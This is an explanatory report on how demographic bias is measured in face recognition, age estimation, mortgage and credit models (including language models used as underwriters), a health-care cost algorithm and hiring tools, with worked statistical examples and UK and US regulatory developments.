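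*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested several systems on public photo collections. On one collection, FairFace, System C had 8.7 times as many false matches for Indian faces as for white ones. Women had 2.5 times the false match rate of men. Seven open systems had smaller gaps on the same faces, with the highest false match rate for any racial group about 3 times the lowest. On another collection, RFW, that ratio ranged from 6 to 19. The size of the gap evidently depends heavily on the photographs as well as the algorithm.

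The same work examined what happens when a forensic expert turns a similarity score into a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(this score if same person) ÷ P(this score if different people)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times as likely if the photographs show one person as if they show two. Using one formula to convert everybody's scores into ratios made the evidence too strong for Indian and Black faces and too weak for white ones. On one collection the groups differed by a factor of 6 to 15, depending on the system, and on RFW by a factor of about 2. An expert who uses the same formula for everyone could therefore give a court exaggerated evidence against a Black defendant.

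### Estimating age from a face

NIST also tests software that estimates a person's age, which websites and shops use to keep children away from restricted goods. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, a shop asks for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, even if the legal age is 18. The serious error is a false positive, in which the software lets a minor through without proof of age. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST* reports that false positive rates in NIST's 2024 results ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on one set of photographs. Its *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives a lowest rate of 1.7% in a later round of results.

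Average errors in age estimation have also fallen since 2014, when the best algorithm NIST tested was wrong by 4.3 years on average, but they differ between groups. In 2024 the errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. In the later round of tests, an algorithm from Innovatrics did well on East Asian, South-East Asian and Eastern European men, and its average error for East Africans of both sexes fell below 3.5 years.

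Average error can hide large differences between groups in how often minors pass an age check. Suppose age estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of four years. A 17-year-old then has a 2.3% chance of being taken for 25 or older. If the software overestimates one group's ages by an average of two years, that chance nearly triples, to 6.7%, while the average error rises only from 3.2 to 3.6 years. The software would also challenge adults in that group less often. False positive rates by group are more useful here than average error, and NIST's *innovatrics 003*, a results page for a single algorithm, plots them by sex for 16-year-olds.

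### The test of the Police National Database

British police search a national collection of about 19 million custody photographs for faces from CCTV, phones and doorbells, which they call retrospective facial recognition. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had the search algorithm, version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, tested independently. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives unusually complete results for a working police system.

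The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, who came from actors' and extras' agencies and the police cadets. It added one picture of each to a database of about 180,000 custody images, split equally between men and women and between white, Asian and Black people. "Asian" here mostly means Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people whose picture it had left out. In the second set, any candidate the system returned was a false match.

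With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database, but it also returned candidates for everyone who wasn't in the database. At a threshold of 0.90, it found 91.9% of the people it should have found and made no false matches. At 0.80, it found 99.0%, and 2.7% of the searches for absent people returned a stranger. At 0.70, it found 99.8%, and the share of searches for absent people that returned a stranger rose to 32.6%.

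The averages conceal large differences:

| Group | Searches returning a stranger, threshold 0.80 | Same, threshold 0.70 | True matches missed, threshold 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.04% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 51.0% | 13.1% |
| Women | 3.8% | 41.7% | 7.1% |
| Men | 1.5% | 23.2% | 9.2% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
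| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% | 33.8% | 9.9% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% | 44.5% | 7.9% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% | 36.9% | 6.1% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 8.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black volunteers is more than 100 times the rate for white volunteers, but that ratio is imprecise. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 points, as it would if a single white volunteer had caused every false match. A second such volunteer would have halved the ratio. The gap itself is clear. It is highly significant at 0.80, and at 0.70, where false matches are common in every group, the rate for Black volunteers is still more than four times the white rate.

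The figure for Black people as a whole combines two problems. Black women had many false matches, while Black men had hardly any but had the most missed matches. The difference in missed matches between Black men and women falls just short of statistical significance. Asian volunteers had many false matches but very few missed ones, as one would expect if the algorithm gives higher scores to any pair of Asian faces.

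The age results seem inconsistent with the forensic tests, in which people aged 50 and over had 2.6 times the average false match rate. The make-up of the database may explain the difference. A false match requires a lookalike, who is usually of similar age. About a quarter of the custody images showed people under 22 and another quarter showed people over 40, but the older group's ages spanned more than 35 years. Older volunteers therefore had fewer people close to their own age with whom they could be confused.

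The police have not disclosed their threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the setting in use finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's tests, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, so the gaps in police use may have been at least as wide, in percentage points, as those in the table's first column. The Home Office said the gaps arose "in a limited set of circumstances".

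A false match puts a stranger from the database under suspicion, usually someone from the same group as the person in the probe. The laboratory calculated which groups these strangers would come from if police searched for people in proportion to arrests, with a threshold of 0.70. Based on its arrest figures, white men would account for 69% of the probes but only 29% of the top-ranked false candidates, compared with 7% and 27% for Asian men and 1% and 9% for Black women. These figures assume the test's evenly balanced database. The real one presumably contains many more white men, who would then receive more of the false matches.

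The test's percentages also differ from the error rates of real searches for other reasons. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly frontal, unlike many CCTV stills, and the national database is about 100 times larger. At that size, the formula for database searches would raise an overall error rate of 2.7% to 94%, but CaraComp reports that only 74% of police searches in the year to March 2026 returned any candidate, right or wrong. Either the searches used a different setting or poor photographs get lower match scores against everyone.

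### Why police returned to the lower threshold

Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

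The police forces judged the system by how often it returned a candidate. That measure rises with wrong candidates as well as right ones, and it would reach 100% with no threshold. As in the call centre that counted calls instead of solved problems, the choice of measure determined which group did worse. The forces wanted more candidates, and because the algorithm's scores were uneven, this led to more false matches for Black women. Those false matches did not require anyone to want them, but by then the police chiefs knew they would occur.

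The complaint may still have been partly justified. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses about seven in every 100 true matches. The loss could be much greater with blurred images, because the right person also scores lower. At the higher threshold, 42 of every 100 police searches no longer returned a candidate, and the published figures don't include how many of the lost candidates were the right person. It would have been much better to base the decision on how many candidates in each group were later confirmed by other evidence.

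According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it disappointing that the Home Office and police had not told the regulator earlier.

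### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. True matches all scored at least 3,981 and comparisons between different people at most 3,051, so any threshold between those numbers produced no errors for any group. The old algorithm could avoid false matches only by missing 8% of the people it should have found.

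Outside that range, differences between groups reappear. At a threshold that lets 5% of searches return a stranger, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences by race were not statistically significant. The rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 42. At a very strict threshold, the algorithm missed 7.5% of true matches for Black volunteers and 2.6% for Asian volunteers.

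A test that finds no errors also doesn't rule out a small error rate. Repeated searches for one person aren't independent, so the number of people matters more than the number of searches, and only 111 of the volunteers were Black. If 2.7% of Black people had a face that caused a false match, a sample of 111 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The photographs were again good and the database small. The results show only that the new algorithm made no mistakes on these photographs at some settings. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it calls the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

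### What causes the gaps

A network trained on too few faces from a group can end up with few features for telling its members apart. NIST's 2019 report gives this explanation some support, because some algorithms from Asian developers lacked the usual large gap in accuracy between Asian and white faces. Those developers probably trained on more Asian faces, but NIST did not examine the training data, so the link between the data and the smaller gap is an inference.

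Poor images widen the gaps between groups, mostly in missed matches. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed photographs to about a kilobyte in different file formats. Compression hardly changed the gap in false matches between ethnic groups, but it widened the gap in missed matches, severely so with JPEG 2000. In the forensic tests, CCTV-quality images increased the false-match ratios slightly, from 6–19 to 9–20 on RFW. Image quality is unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps in the police algorithm, since the laboratory photographed all its volunteers with the same cameras under similar conditions.

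Dark skin reflects less light, so a badly exposed photograph may record less detail. This could contribute to missed matches, but it doesn't explain the false matches well. With the Cognitec algorithm at 0.80, Black men had a false-match rate of 0.4%, far below the 9.9% for Black women and 5.3% for Asian men. Skin reflectance can't easily explain such a large difference between Black men and Black women. Missed matches also varied with the software. The old algorithm missed more Black men than Black women, while the new one, at its strict threshold, missed more Black women. Both algorithms were tested on the same photographs, which suggests that the change came from what each had learned.

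The threshold determines how many of the differences in scores become errors, but it doesn't create those differences. An operator could set a separate threshold for each group, but this would require knowing or guessing the race of an unknown person.

Cognitec replied that the test used old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the current version is 5.9, and quotes the company as saying that upgrades since 5.5 have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. That may well be true, and Idemia's results show that an algorithm can do much better on these faces. Cognitec's objection is fair when the test is used to judge face recognition in general, but the results still matter to people whose photographs the police were searching with version 5.5. Testing 5.9 on the same volunteers would be an easy way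 to check the company's claim.

### Inspection and planned law in the UK

The Home Office's main defence was that trained staff look at every candidate before anyone acts on it. It asked the police inspectorate to check, and the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users had submitted blurred photographs or pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

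These findings weaken the defence but do not refute it, since the serious failures appear to be few. Even a rare failure could affect many people, though, because police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection. The same inspectorate had urged forces a year earlier to "fully exploit" the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

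Unequal treatment can also begin before the software runs. South Wales Police officers use a different algorithm, NeoFace, to scan people's faces with a phone. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people scanned in 2025, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested. The scans covered only 271 people. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that an earlier laboratory test found no demographic variation in accuracy for this use. Even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone, minorities are scanned disproportionately often and so face more chances of a mistake.

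On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new legal framework. An independent watchdog would oversee police use and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police technologies would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and forces would have to follow a statutory code of practice. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans but asks what powers and resources the watchdog will have and how national technical standards will emerge. The government has not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

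Some police forces have acted without waiting for a new law. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Forces can start using the Idemia algorithm in 2027, though the Home Office had expected it to be in operation in 2026. A duty to test for bias will achieve little unless it also covers the threshold police use. The Cognitec algorithm produced no false matches for any group at a threshold of 0.90, but at 0.80 there was a large racial gap in false matches.

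## Outcome data from lending and health care

Banks and hospitals keep records of what happened to people after a system scored them. Unlike a paired test, these records can show how many real people got a loan, what they paid for it and whether they repaid it. But the groups being compared may differ in ways the records omit. A lender that rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income may be reacting to debts the researcher can't see. Repayment records also cover only people who received a loan.

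### How much of the mortgage gap remains after controls

US mortgage lenders report their decisions and applicants' race under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2023 denial rates for conventional home-purchase loans as 16.6% for Black applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic white applicants.

Most of this gap disappears when researchers compare applicants with similar finances. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* estimates that Black applicants were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be denied than white ones, Asian applicants 2.2 points and Latinx applicants 1.5 points. These differences are still large relative to the sample's overall denial rate of 3.8%. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential HMDA data and found remaining gaps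 of only one to two points.

Even gaps of that size can arise without unequal treatment. Suppose a lender denies 2% of applicants who have savings and 12% of those who don't, whatever their race. If 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants have savings, the denial rates are 4% and 6%. A researcher who has no data on savings would find a two-point racial gap.

Bhutta and colleagues found evidence of factors missing from their data in the recommendations of government-backed underwriting software, which doesn't receive the applicant's race. If its recommendations still differ by race after the researchers control for the factors they can observe, the software must be using information they lack. They conclude that this information explains at least part of the remaining racial gap in denials, and that unequal treatment has recently played a smaller role than earlier research suggested.

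But controls can also hide unfairness. A study that compares people with equal credit scores can't detect a fault in the scores themselves.

### Interest rates at online and traditional lenders

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, take over the default risk on many US mortgages. Their fee depends on factors such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Once a lender has passed on the risk, it has no default-related reason to charge two borrowers in the same risk category different rates. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this arrangement to avoid much of the missing-data problem.

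In a working paper, Bartlett and colleagues found that Latinx and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more in interest on purchase mortgages and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a difference of 7.9 adds about $200 to the first year's interest on a $250,000 loan. They estimated the total cost at $765 million a year, then reduced the estimate to just over $450 million in the published version (2022).

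Online lending did not reliably close the gap in interest rates. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was similar at online and other lenders. Online lenders had a smaller gap than other lenders on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) in 2009–2015 and on FHA-insured refinancing in 2018–2019. The overall gap was largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. A pricing system that charges more where customers compare fewer offers could produce this pattern even if it estimated everyone's credit risk correctly.

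*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports almost no difference in loan costs between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers who dealt with the same bank and loan officer. The national gap is larger, possibly because minority borrowers more often use expensive lenders. The paper also reports gaps in access to loans, even among applicants handled by the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost, but it may not have caused these differences, since lenders that automate may differ from those that don't.

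### Thin files make scores less accurate

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, examined the credit scores that most of these studies use as a control. They linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on property, income and race, and tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default for different groups of mortgage applicants.

The researchers also included rejected applicants by checking whether they fell at least 90 days behind on another loan or credit card within two years. More than 90% of all applicants had one. This is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, since someone might stop paying a credit card but keep paying a mortgage. Among approved borrowers, though, the two kinds of default were closely related.

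Blattner and Nelson measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The accuracy gap may have arisen because the model fit the majority's pattern and applied it to everyone. To test this, the researchers built models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Training a separate model for each group hardly changed the gap, and neither did giving the groups equal weight. The patterns that predicted default were much the same in every group.

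Differences in the length, variety and default history of credit files explained more of the accuracy gap, about half. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have a past default, which made their future harder to predict. Adding data on payday loans did not reduce the rest of the gap, which may partly reflect less stable incomes.

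A lender that knows a score is noisy should rely on it less. In a simple version of Blattner and Nelson's lending model,

estimate = group average + w × (score − group average)

w = variance of true creditworthiness ÷ (that variance + variance of the noise)

Suppose true creditworthiness has a variance of 1 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1.1 in the second, which matches the ratio of 2.2 they estimated for non-minority and minority applicants. The weight w is 0.80 for the first group and 0.45 for the second. If both groups have the same average, and one applicant from each scores one point above it, their estimates are 0.80 and 0.45 above the average. A lender that requires 0.6 above the average will approve the first applicant and reject the second.

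Noise can also help applicants who score below average. Two applicants who score one point below average get estimates of −0.80 and −0.45, and a lenient lender might accept only the second, whose score is noisier. Noisy scores therefore lower a group's approval rate only when the cut-off is above the group's average. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approvals, though this figure depends on their model's assumptions. A rejected applicant also misses a chance to build a fuller credit history, so a thin file can lead to another rejection later.

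### More accurate models can widen the gap

A more accurate model can increase the differences between racial groups in predicted risk and loan approvals, even if it ignores race. Suppose an old model puts every applicant's risk of default at 6%. A new one distinguishes people with steady incomes, whose risk is 3%, from people with irregular incomes, whose risk is 9%. If 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have steady incomes, their average predicted risks become 5.4% and 6.6%. A lender that accepts risks of up to 7% would have approved everyone under the old model, but now approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants.

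*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market, the switch also increased differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them.

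They considered two explanations for the wider gaps. A flexible model can find real patterns that a simple one misses, like the income pattern above, or it can infer a person's race from other inputs. They attributed the gaps mainly to the first. If they are right, removing proxies for race would do little to narrow the gaps.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Researchers have also run paired tests on mortgage applications. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) varied the stated race and credit score in real HMDA applications and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. In the 2025 version, they report similar patterns in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

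On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than an otherwise identical white applicant to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. With the main model, GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap between Black and white applicants was 8.5 percentage points for those with average credit scores and 13.3 for those with low ones. Hispanic and older applicants also got worse recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence of a difference between men and women. Racial gaps also appeared when the application didn't state race but included a name or city that hinted at it.

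Bowen and colleagues then compared the models' suggestions with real loans. The racial gap in suggested rates disappeared after adjustment for credit risk when the models had no information about borrowers' race. When given a borrower's race, the models suggested higher rates for Black borrowers, although Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. On this evidence, the models' use of race would not have helped a lender predict repayment.

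Agarwal and colleagues never mentioned the applicant's race. They took 8,373 applications from neighbourhoods with many minority residents, all of which real lenders had denied, and made a second version of each. The copy had the same finances but gave the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Four small open models judged both versions. These are the average differences in denial rates under the basic prompt:

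| Model | Extra denials in the minority neighbourhood |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points |

The reasons for denial also differed, even in the model with almost no gap in decisions. Among applications that Mistral denied in both versions, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% when they were placed in Hispanic neighbourhoods of New York and 7.7% when they were placed in white ones. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason given only as "Other". Several models also cited poor collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the loan was the same share of the home's value in both versions.

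The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, so the study tested a very obvious proxy. The prompt also lacked a credit score, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that they did not use the chat format that most of the models were trained on.

Instructions reduced the gaps in one experiment but had mixed effects in the other. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates from 35 basis points to 14. Among the small models, telling Llama-3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A reminder of the law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8. The reason for the different results is unclear because the experiments used different models, racial signals and financial details.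 A lender would have to test an instruction on its own system before relying on it.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally don't record applicants' race, and neither do credit reports. Auditors therefore often estimate it from the surname and address, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. If surname and address are independent within each racial group, Bayes' rule gives

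P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

The last term is the share of the whole racial group that lives in the area. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, 55% are white and 5% belong to other groups. Suppose also that 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans live in the area, along with 1 in every 100,000 members of each other group.

| | Surname | Area, per 100,000 | Product | Probability |
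| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 | 73% |
| White | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Other | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 2% |

The surname alone suggests that the person is white, but the surname and address together suggest that the person is probably Black. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group, as Blattner and Nelson did, will count all such people as Black and misclassify 27% of them.

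Random errors in race labels make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black and 80% of white applicants. If 27% of the people an auditor labels Black are really white, and 10% of those labelled white are really Black, the measured approval rates are 65.4% and 78%, so the true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 12.6.

In practice, errors in race labels are unlikely to be random. A Black family in a mostly white suburb is more likely to be labelled white and may also be richer than average. Mislabelling such families lowers the apparent approval rate of Black applicants and can make the gap look too large. Blattner and Nelson checked their labels against the race that borrowers reported on mortgage applications and found a high correlation. This check is harder for lenders whose customers never state their race.

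### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A lender that has estimates of applicants' race can compare how different models affect each racial group before choosing one. Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B would repay, and neither model approves anyone who wouldn't.

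| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved in A | 76 | 68 |
| Approved in B | 44 | 52 |
| Good applicants rejected (A + B) | 4 + 16 | 12 + 8 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Impact ratio | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The lender loses no accuracy by choosing Model 2, so Model 2 could qualify as the "equally effective alternative" in the third step of a disparate-impact claim. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) draws on the existence of such equally accurate alternatives, known as model multiplicity, to argue that fairness does not always reduce accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) suggests that nearly every system with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative. It argues that companies should make reasonable efforts to find one, because the people who sue them have rarely been able to.

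A developer can train many versions with different inputs and settings, discard the less accurate ones and compare the rest by their approval rates for each group. Another method is to train a model to minimise its error plus a penalty for the gap in approval rates between groups. The developer needs to know or estimate each person's group to compare the rates, but the final model doesn't have to use it as an input.

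The model that looks least discriminatory in testing may owe its result to chance. If 100 equally discriminatory models each approved about half of group B, and each was tested on a separate sample of 1,000 people from that group, the highest approval rate would be about four percentage points above average by chance. Developers should therefore check the chosen model on new applicants. Switching to Model 2 also raises a moral objection, because eight good applicants in group A lose their loans. But Model 1 rejected 27% of the good applicants in B and only 5% of those in A, so keeping it is hard to defend as the neutral choice. Searching for a better model also can't supply information missing from a thin credit file.

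### The Apple Card and Earnest cases

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

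The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. The department's staff ran a regression analysis on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. The bank also explained its decisions about the people who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit files, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

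The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Cardholders had to wait six months to appeal a credit limit, and the law required an explanation only when a bank refused credit altogether. The finding is strong evidence that the bank did not treat men and women with similar files differently, but it doesn't show that those files fairly measured how reliably women repay. The department itself called for changes to credit scoring.

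The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that a lending model at Earnest, a student-loan company, used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. A graduate with a perfect payment record could lose points because other borrowers from the same college had defaulted.

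A regression like New York's could miss this problem if it included the college's default rate as a legitimate credit characteristic. Applicants whose colleges had the same default rate would get similar results, so the default rate would seem to explain the disparity.

The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions and had automatically rejected people because of their immigration status. ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process in which such "knockout rules" removed applicants early. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the college variable and the immigration rule, and report regularly on its compliance. The case was settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

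### US credit rules in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. Its implementing regulation, Regulation B, had provided for disparate-impact claims since 1977 under an "effects test". On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes this test, effective July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

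The bureau argues that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that this reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the new reading.

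Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal, and the rule does not change state laws or the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists Massachusetts, California and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. Massachusetts could still bring a case like the one against Earnest under state law, but a lender in a state with weaker rules now has less legal reason to look for a fairer model.

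### The algorithm that used cost to measure medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, is the best-known outcome study in health care. It examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider those in roughly the top half.

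The algorithm did not use race, but at the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

The disparity arose because the company had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because patients who get less care cost less, the algorithm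 tended to score Black patients as needing less help than equally sick white patients.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same kind of data, again without race as an input, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The choice of target therefore caused the difference. The number of illnesses is still a proxy, since the sickest patients are not always the ones extra care would help most.

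The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Soon after the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth, the maker's parent company, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied, reasonably, that the cost score was only one of several pieces of information and that doctors were supposed to use their own judgment too. But at the hospital in the study, doctors' decisions had corrected only a small part of the bias.

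In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health-care organisations that receive federal money to look for tools that support decisions about patients and use inputs measuring race, sex, age or other protected traits, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost algorithm had no race input, so a hospital that checked only for one could have missed the problem with its target.

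## Hiring systems in court and under compulsory audit

Employers seldom publish hiring data comparable to the mortgage data that US lenders must report, so outsiders have learned about working hiring systems mostly from journalists, lawsuits and legally required audits. This evidence concerns real hiring products, unlike the résumé experiments on public chatbots. But companies usually withhold the most useful figures, and none of the cases below has yet led a court to find that a machine-learned score discriminated.

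### Amazon, HireVue and iTutorGroup

In 2014 Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers made it ignore those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't find other proxies for gender, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

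A shortage of women among the applicants doesn't fully explain why the model penalised the word "women's". If the few women had succeeded as often as the men, penalising the word would have done little to help a model predict success. Either the labels favoured men, or the model rewarded résumés for resembling earlier, mostly male ones. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* supports the first explanation, since it describes the training material as hiring data that revealed a tendency to hire men, but exactly which label the engineers used is unclear.

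HireVue sells video interviews scored by software, which once used applicants' facial movements as well as their words. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. It said its language analysis had improved so much that the facial data added little, but did not concede that the feature was biased.

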